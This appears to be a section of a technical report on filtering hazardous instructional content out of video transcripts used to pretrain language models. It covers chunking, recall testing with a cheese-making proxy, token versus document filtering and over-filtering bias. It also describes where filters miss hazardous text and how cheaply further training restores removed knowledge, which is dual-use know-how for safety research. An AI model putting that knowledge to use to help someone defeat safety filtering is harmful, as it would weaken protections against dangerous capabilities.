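The experiments above used fairly short texts, but an instructional passage may be part of a much longer video. Suppose an hour-long video has a transcript of 11,400 tokens, and three minutes of it (570 tokens) are about the subject a filter is meant to detect. Suppose also that the classifier's score is the share of the text about that subject.

| Text scored at once | Relevant tokens | Score |
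|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript, 11,400 tokens | 570 | 0.05 |
| Chunk of 8,192 tokens | 570 | 0.07 |
| Chunk of 1,000 tokens with the whole passage | 570 | 0.57 |
| Chunk of 1,000 tokens with half the passage | 285 | 0.29 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter would catch the passage only if it used short chunks and no boundary fell near the middle of the passage. Overlapping chunks make detection more reliable. If a new 1,000-token chunk starts every 500 tokens, at least one chunk will contain 535 or more of the relevant tokens, which is enough for a score above 0.5.

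O'Brien and colleagues' much lower cut-off of 0.0105 would catch the passage in every row. In this simplified model, it would even catch 40 seconds of relevant talk in an hour-long transcript scored as a whole. Real classifiers don't simply average the evidence across a text. One distinctive phrase might raise the score of a long text, or a short passage surrounded by other talk might have little effect on the score. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* may have had little training on such passages, because its labels applied to whole documents, many of which were papers on a single subject.

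One disadvantage of short chunks is that they can separate a passage from the words that explain it. If the technician names the agar in the second minute and calls it "this stuff" while pouring it in the tenth, a 1,000-token chunk, which covers about five minutes, will contain "this stuff" but not the name. An 8,192-token chunk would contain both.

Second, more chunks give the filter more chances to make a mistake. If each harmless chunk has a 1 percent chance of being wrongly flagged, independently of the others, a 12-minute lesson with three chunks has about a 3 percent chance of removal. An hour-long lesson has an 11 percent chance with 12 chunks and a 20 percent chance with 22 overlapping chunks. The filter would remove long videos from the corpus more often than short ones, even if they were no more dangerous.

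O'Brien and colleagues' filter removes whole documents, so it would discard the entire transcript of an hour-long video over three relevant minutes. Rathi and Radford's token filter would remove only the relevant part. They tested two ways of doing this. In one, the unwanted tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces the tokens. The placeholder gave stronger protection. Restoring the largest model's medical knowledge took about four times as much additional training text as with the first method.

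Their classifier classifies each token using the words on both sides of it, which could suit speech. They wanted it to mark whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", not only "catheter". To create training examples, they first marked tokens strongly linked to medicine, then neighbouring tokens with a weaker link. In a transcript, a classifier trained this way might mark "tip it in" when it comes right after the name of the material. It would have much less evidence if the presenter had named the material several minutes earlier.

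## Testing and improving a hazard filter for transcripts

A corpus builder can measure how much accuracy a hazard filter loses on speech by running it on the same lessons in three forms: written text, natural talk and a speech recognizer's transcript of that talk. The lessons don't have to be dangerous, because the builder can use two closely related harmless subjects, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine and biology.

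### A test with cheese-making

Suppose the filter's target is cheese-making and the neighbouring subject it should leave alone is other cooking. Cheese-making has rare terms, such as "rennet" (an enzyme that curdles milk), and its temperatures and times matter. The tester builds a cheese filter in the same way as the hazard filter, with the same kind of keyword list, classifier and training documents, and then follows these steps:

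1. Collect a few hundred written documents on cheese-making, and as many on other cooking, that the filter never saw in training.
2. Make a spoken-style version of each. The best way is to ask cooks to explain the same steps while they work, without a script, and to type out exactly what they say. A language model can write spoken-style versions more cheaply, but the prompt shouldn't tell it to keep every technical term.
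3. Record the speech. People with different accents and microphones can read the generated scripts aloud. A synthetic voice is cheaper, and the tester can add echo and background noise to it, as Shapira and colleagues did.
4. Transcribe the recordings with the speech recognizer and cleaning steps that the corpus uses.
5. Run the filter on all three versions with the same cut-off.

The results for 300 cheese-making lessons might look like this (the numbers are invented):

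| Version | Lessons caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Written document | 291 | 97% |
| Spoken-style version, typed correctly | 264 | 88% |
| Transcript from the recognizer | 237 | 79% |

Here the speaking style lowers recall by nine percentage points, and transcription lowers it by another nine. A better speech recognizer can recover only the loss from transcription. The false positive rate for each version comes from the cooking documents.

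The tester should also paste three-minute passages on cheese into hour-long cooking transcripts and run the filter again to see how many of the passages it misses.

The main weakness of this test is that it measures a way of building filters rather than the hazard filter itself, which may do better or worse. For example, speech recognizers may transcribe "rennet" more accurately than the terms on a biological keyword list. An auditor with access to the real filter can add harmless documents that it should catch, such as the research papers on proxy topics that O'Brien and colleagues used.

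### How many lessons the test needs

If a filter's true recall is 95 percent, the chance that it catches all of *n* relevant lessons is 0.95^*n*, which is 5.1 percent for 58 lessons and 4.8 percent for 59. A tester therefore needs at least 59 relevant lessons and no misses to claim at least 95 percent recall with 95 percent confidence. Claiming at least 99 percent recall with the same confidence takes 299 relevant lessons and no misses.

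A test with only 59 lessons often fails good filters. One with a true recall of 99 percent would catch all 59 only 55 percent of the time. A larger test can allow some misses and support the same claim:

| Misses allowed | Relevant lessons needed | Chance that a filter with 99% recall passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

These figures assume that the lessons are independent. Fifty-nine lessons from one presenter are much weaker evidence, because a recognizer that mishears "rennet" once in that voice will probably mishear it again.

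The false positive rate needs a separate check, because a filter with a seemingly low rate can still remove many harmless transcripts. At a rate of 5 percent, a filter run on a million transcripts removes about 50,000 harmless ones.

### Checking real transcripts by hand

Staged recordings can't include everything that happens in real videos, so the tester also has to examine part of the corpus. Random sampling is slow when relevant transcripts are rare. If one in 10,000 is relevant, the tester would have to check about 590,000 transcripts to find 59. At two minutes each, that is nearly 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

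A small sample of the transcripts that the filter passed can be falsely reassuring. Suppose the filter flags 50,000 of a million transcripts, and specialists confirm that 95 of those are hazardous. They then check 1,000 of the other 950,000 and find nothing. The hazardous share of those 950,000 could still be 0.3 percent, or about 2,850 missed transcripts, so the filter's recall could be as low as 3 percent.

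Choosing a more common stand-in subject can reduce the work. If one transcript in 100 is about cheese, 5,900 transcripts should contain about 59 relevant ones, and checking all 5,900 takes about 200 hours.

To estimate a filter's recall on a rare hazardous subject, a tester can look for relevant transcripts with a method that doesn't depend on the filter. If a search of video titles finds 50 relevant transcripts and the filter flagged 40 of them, its recall on that group is 80 percent. Its recall on all transcripts about the subject is probably lower, since a presenter who names the subject in the title is also likely to name it clearly in the video. Combining several searches and checking transcripts that scored just below the cut-off would reduce this bias.

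Because the trained models scored low on biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues inferred that their filters had high recall. They didn't measure the filters' accuracy on the actual training data, since labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. Their inference is reasonable for their web corpus, but no one can make it for transcripts without first training a model on them.

### Ways to recover lost recall

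Lowering the classifier's cut-off is the easiest remedy and has the best evidence. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million parameters on text filtered at several cut-offs. Stricter filtering separated medical knowledge from other knowledge better once the models were large enough, though it made every model somewhat worse in general. But a lower cut-off helps only with transcripts that reach the classifier, so the developer may also have to relax the keyword list or bypass it.

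To match terms by sound, the developer can have a synthetic voice read each listed term, transcribe the recordings, and add the recognizer's wrong spellings to the list. A search for "agar" would then also find "auger", including in carpentry videos, so the filter should still require a second term before it escalates a document.

Titles and channel names can supply a term that the speech recognizer got wrong, because a person usually typed them. A video called "Pouring agar plates" is easy to identify even if the transcript says "auger" throughout. The developer has to keep titles and channel names with the transcripts and should treat them as a reason to look more closely at a video. Removing a whole channel because of a few videos could delete years of ordinary chemistry lessons.

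Training a filter on real transcripts should help most with everyday wording. In the experiments on political text, a few hundred labelled speeches helped more than a very large number of written statements, while artificial hesitations helped little with requests that people actually spoke. Rathi and Radford found that a classifier's performance also depends on the text its base model was pretrained on. A model with 65 million parameters, pretrained on educational web pages, identified medical words on such pages better than ModernBERT-Large, which is six times its size. (Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.834 and 0.812.) A developer could similarly pretrain a small model on transcripts before training it to recognize hazards, but finding enough hazardous transcripts for the second step is difficult.

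A large language model can judge transcripts without special training, but the evidence for its reliability is mixed. In Ivry and Watanabe's test on unsafe conversations, one such judge lost over a third of its sensitivity on nearly perfect transcripts, while another improved. The computation is manageable, since a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 6.6 × 10^20 operations to read a million transcripts of the Common Pile's average length, about 2 percent of what O'Brien and colleagues used to train one of their models. ModernBERT-Large needs less than a hundredth of the large model's computation, so a sensible compromise is to screen transcripts with it first and give the large model only the doubtful cases.

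| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cut-off | Direct, but from web pages (Rathi and Radford) | Almost none | Removes more harmless text |
| Matching by sound | Indirect: recognizers often write similar-sounding words | Low | Flags everyday words that sound like listed terms |
| Titles and channel names | Indirect: subtitles helped a recognizer with rare words | Low | Can penalize a whole channel |
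| Training on real transcripts | Related tests on political speeches | Specialists' time for labelling | May overfit to a few known examples |
| Filtering before and after rewriting | Reasoning from known transcription errors | A second run of the filter | Adds the false positives of both runs |
| Large model as judge | Mixed results on unsafe conversations | About 2% of a small training run per million transcripts | Sensitivity varies between models |

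### Whether to filter before or after rewriting

A developer that can filter only once should do so after a language model has corrected the transcripts. If the filter runs first, it may pass a hazardous lesson because the speech recognizer wrote "auger" instead of "agar". The language model may then correct the word and tidy up the steps, leaving clear instructions in the corpus that no filter has checked.

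Filtering only after the rewrite also has a weakness, because the language model may replace a garbled but recognizable term with a fluent wrong one, or remove a phrase that the classifier would have caught. Running the filter on both versions and removing the lesson if either is flagged avoids most of these losses. If the filter catches 80 percent of relevant lessons in the raw transcripts and 85 percent in the rewritten ones, the two runs together catch at least 85 percent, and more if some lessons are flagged only in the raw version.

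Combining the runs can also increase false positives. If each run wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless transcripts, the two together wrongly flag between 5 and 10 percent, depending on how often both flag the same ones. The cheese-making test can measure both effects if the tester adds the rewritten transcript as a fourth version.

### Filtering tokens instead of whole documents

Rathi and Radford's token filter removes only the relevant words, so a developer can set a stricter cut-off than with a document filter and still lose less of the harmless text.

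Labelling individual tokens to train the classifier is the hard part. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They selected 600 features associated with medicine and labelled a token as strongly medical if at least two of them were far more active than usual. They then trained a small classifier on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, and used it to filter the corpus.

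The largest model trained on the filtered text scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. Token filtering also made the model easier to control. When the researchers taught models to refuse health questions, the one trained on text with placeholders in place of medical tokens refused them twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered text, without refusing ordinary requests more often. The model trained on document-filtered text refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

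Imperfect labels did considerable damage. The best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of its decisions to imitate worse classifiers. Flipping 5 percent of them raises the error rate to about 15 percent:

> error rate = 1 − (0.89 × 0.95) − (0.05 × 0.11) = 0.149

Even small increases in error made filtering much less effective, although the loss levelled off at high error rates. A stricter cut-off restored much of the lost effectiveness in larger models but somewhat reduced general ability.

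Crude labels did less harm than random errors. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse at marking tokens. In another test, a model with 13 million parameters supplied the labels for a larger one. The larger model outperformed the small one at classifying tokens but did worse than it at classifying documents. These results are encouraging for transcripts, where a developer may have to rely on crude labels at first.

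However, speech recognition errors tend to repeat rather than occur at random, which could leave a complete procedure in the corpus even when the average error rate is low.

### What recall is enough

The recall a developer needs depends on how many copies of a procedure the corpus contains. A filter with 95 percent recall misses a single copy 5 percent of the time. If ten presenters explain the same procedure and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that the filter misses at least one copy is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. Raising recall to 99 percent lowers that chance to just under 10 percent. With 100 copies, even a filter with 99 percent recall misses at least one about 63 percent of the time.

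A surviving copy matters only if the model learns from it. The *Deep Ignorance* models give the best available evidence on how filtering affects a model's knowledge of risky biology. O'Brien and colleagues compared two filters at two stages of training. The strong filter used only the keyword list, and the weak one added the classifier.

| Main training stage | Final training stage | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge |
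|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strong | Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Weak | Weak | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Weak | Strong | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Random guessing would score 25 percent on either biology test. The multiple-choice test leaves out 405 questions that three other models answered correctly from the options alone. In the harder test, the model never sees the options together, and its answer is the one to which it assigns the highest probability. All four filtered models scored close to chance on this harder test.

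The filters' strength made little difference to the scores, even though the strong one removed nearly twice as many documents in the final stage (9.36 percent, against 4.96 percent). But both filters begin with the same keyword list, so these scores don't measure what a model would learn from a large number of transcripts that the list had missed. A weak filter may therefore not be good enough for transcripts.

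The team also released a model trained on data filtered with the higher classifier cut-off of 0.5, which removed only 0.94 percent of documents in the main stage. Comparing this model's biology scores with those of the other models would show what a less sensitive classifier misses.

### The 300-million-token test

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the finished models further on research papers about the proxy topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

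The test shows that the web documents the filter missed hadn't left the models with knowledge that was easy to revive. A million hours of video might contain about 340 million tokens of usable instructions on all subjects, close to the 305 million used in the test, but the result doesn't establish that leaked transcripts could do little harm. The test measured what an attacker can add to a finished model, whereas leaked text is present while the model forms most of its knowledge. The learning rate was also 15 times lower than the peak rate in pretraining. The 305 million tokens came from two passes over the same papers, and papers explain methods differently from a person demonstrating them.

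Other experiments give very different figures for how much text it takes to undo filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data of a one-billion-parameter model. After further training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, as much text as 21 average Common Pile transcripts, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Predicting the next word of a medical paper is easier than answering specialist questions, which probably explains much of the difference between the figures, but neither figure is a safe limit for leaked text.

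Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that assembling such text is the real obstacle, since the proxy dataset and its questions cost over $200,000 to make. A filter that lets instructions into the corpus removes that obstacle for everyone who uses the model.

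### Leaving a known amount of text in

The most relevant experiment is in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project from Anthropic's fellows programme. The researchers trained small models on simple stories in English and Spanish, tried to prevent them from learning Spanish, and deliberately varied how much of the Spanish text the filter missed. The models' Spanish improved quickly as soon as the filter missed even a little. The training data had about 720 million Spanish tokens, so a filter with 99 percent recall still left about 7.2 million.

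Shilov and colleagues propose a method that tolerates misses better. In one experiment, text labelled as Spanish could change only a small reserved part of the network during training, and the developer deleted that part at the end. Unlabelled Spanish text also changed mostly that part. When 144 million Spanish tokens, 20 percent of the total, were left unlabelled, the finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 percent of the missed amount. In a second experiment, on biology in Wikipedia, the method required about 5 percent more computation to reach the same general ability.

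A language is a poor proxy for a single procedure, because it appears in every sentence and takes many examples to learn. The experiment shows that a filter with high recall can still leave enough text to affect what a model learns, but it doesn't establish what recall a filter for instructional video needs. The same design would work with cheese-making. A developer could train several small models, each on a corpus that keeps 0, 1, 5 or 20 percent of the cheese-making transcripts, and compare how well they answer questions about making cheese.

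It is also unclear whether larger models need better filters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Shilov and colleagues expect larger models to need more accurate classifiers, because research on planted text suggests that the number of examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as it grows. Both can be true, because Rathi and Radford compared each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. The gap between them can widen because the unfiltered model improves faster, even if the filtered model also learns more from the text that remains. For safety, how much the filtered model knows matters more than the gap.

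Developers can also train a model against the documents they remove. Glarou and Jaggi interrupted training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had filtered out. For a model with a billion parameters, undoing this took about 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. The model also became worse at medical text it had never seen, so suppressing written procedures might weaken what a model learns from transcripts that the filter missed. However, the method reduced the model's performance in biology somewhat more than filtering alone did.

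A low average score can hide gaps. When Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models, one virus family accounted for about 78 percent of the total loss in one of their largest models. Auditors should therefore report recall separately for each hazardous subject.

Even a filter with perfect recall wouldn't guarantee a safe model. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that models still produced unsafe images 13 to 23 percent of the time when their training data contained essentially none.

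The effect is probably smaller for technical procedures because they depend on exact facts, whereas an unsafe picture can combine familiar harmless elements. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether models can assemble dangerous capabilities from harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could answer biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering offers little protection when a model can search the web.

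### What over-filtering removes

The main objection to a strict filter is that it deletes useful teaching. A filter with a 5 percent false positive rate would remove 50,000 of every million harmless transcripts, or about 235 million tokens. That is only 0.002 percent of a ten-trillion-token corpus, but the losses would be concentrated in subjects close to the hazard and could include most of the spoken lessons on school microbiology.

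False positives can also be far from the hazardous subject. O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed an article on oil prices and a page about a college basketball tournament, both of which mentioned Covid-19. The filtered models' general scores stayed within about two points of the unfiltered model's, which is good evidence against the claim that filtering cripples a model. The scores are less reassuring for a microbiology teacher, because broad tests contain few questions about any one subject. The team warns that removing so much text may affect models in ways that standard tests don't detect.

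Another objection is that filters may remove more speech from some groups than from others. O'Brien and colleagues mention cultural bias as a known problem in content moderation and cite work on how removing toxic language can marginalize minority voices. A hazard filter might behave differently from a toxicity filter. Speech recognizers also make more errors on some accents and dialects. Because of those errors, a keyword list would find fewer terms and remove less, while a classifier might give unfamiliar wording a higher score and remove more.

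An auditor can check whether a particular filter wrongly flags some groups of speakers more often than others by comparing its false positive rates on harmless lessons from each group. With about 430 lessons per group, the auditor has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5 percent and 10 percent. If the rates differ, it is better to add more speakers from the affected group to the classifier's training data than to raise the cut-off for everyone.

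Token filtering and a second-stage judge both reduce the damage the filter does. A developer can also give trusted users access to the removed knowledge, for example through a separate database or a second version of the model, as O'Brien et al. and Shilov et al. suggest.

Mohri and Duchi (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that large models with enough training can learn useful things even from text that developers normally discard as poor. This is a reason to keep rambling but harmless lessons. It also means that a developer shouldn't count on recognition errors to make a hazardous procedure useless if the filter misses it, since a large model may learn from a garbled version.

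Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, object that the same filters can remove history or political opinion. They cite reports that Chinese companies already use keyword lists to remove politically sensitive material from training data. They want safety research to continue, but call for better auditing and for competition between models. For transcripts, a developer could publicly describe the subjects its filter targets, report how many videos it removed under each, and let independent reviewers check a sample of the removed videos. Reviewers could then see whether a filter for dangerous biology had also removed a lesson on pouring agar or a speech about public health policy.
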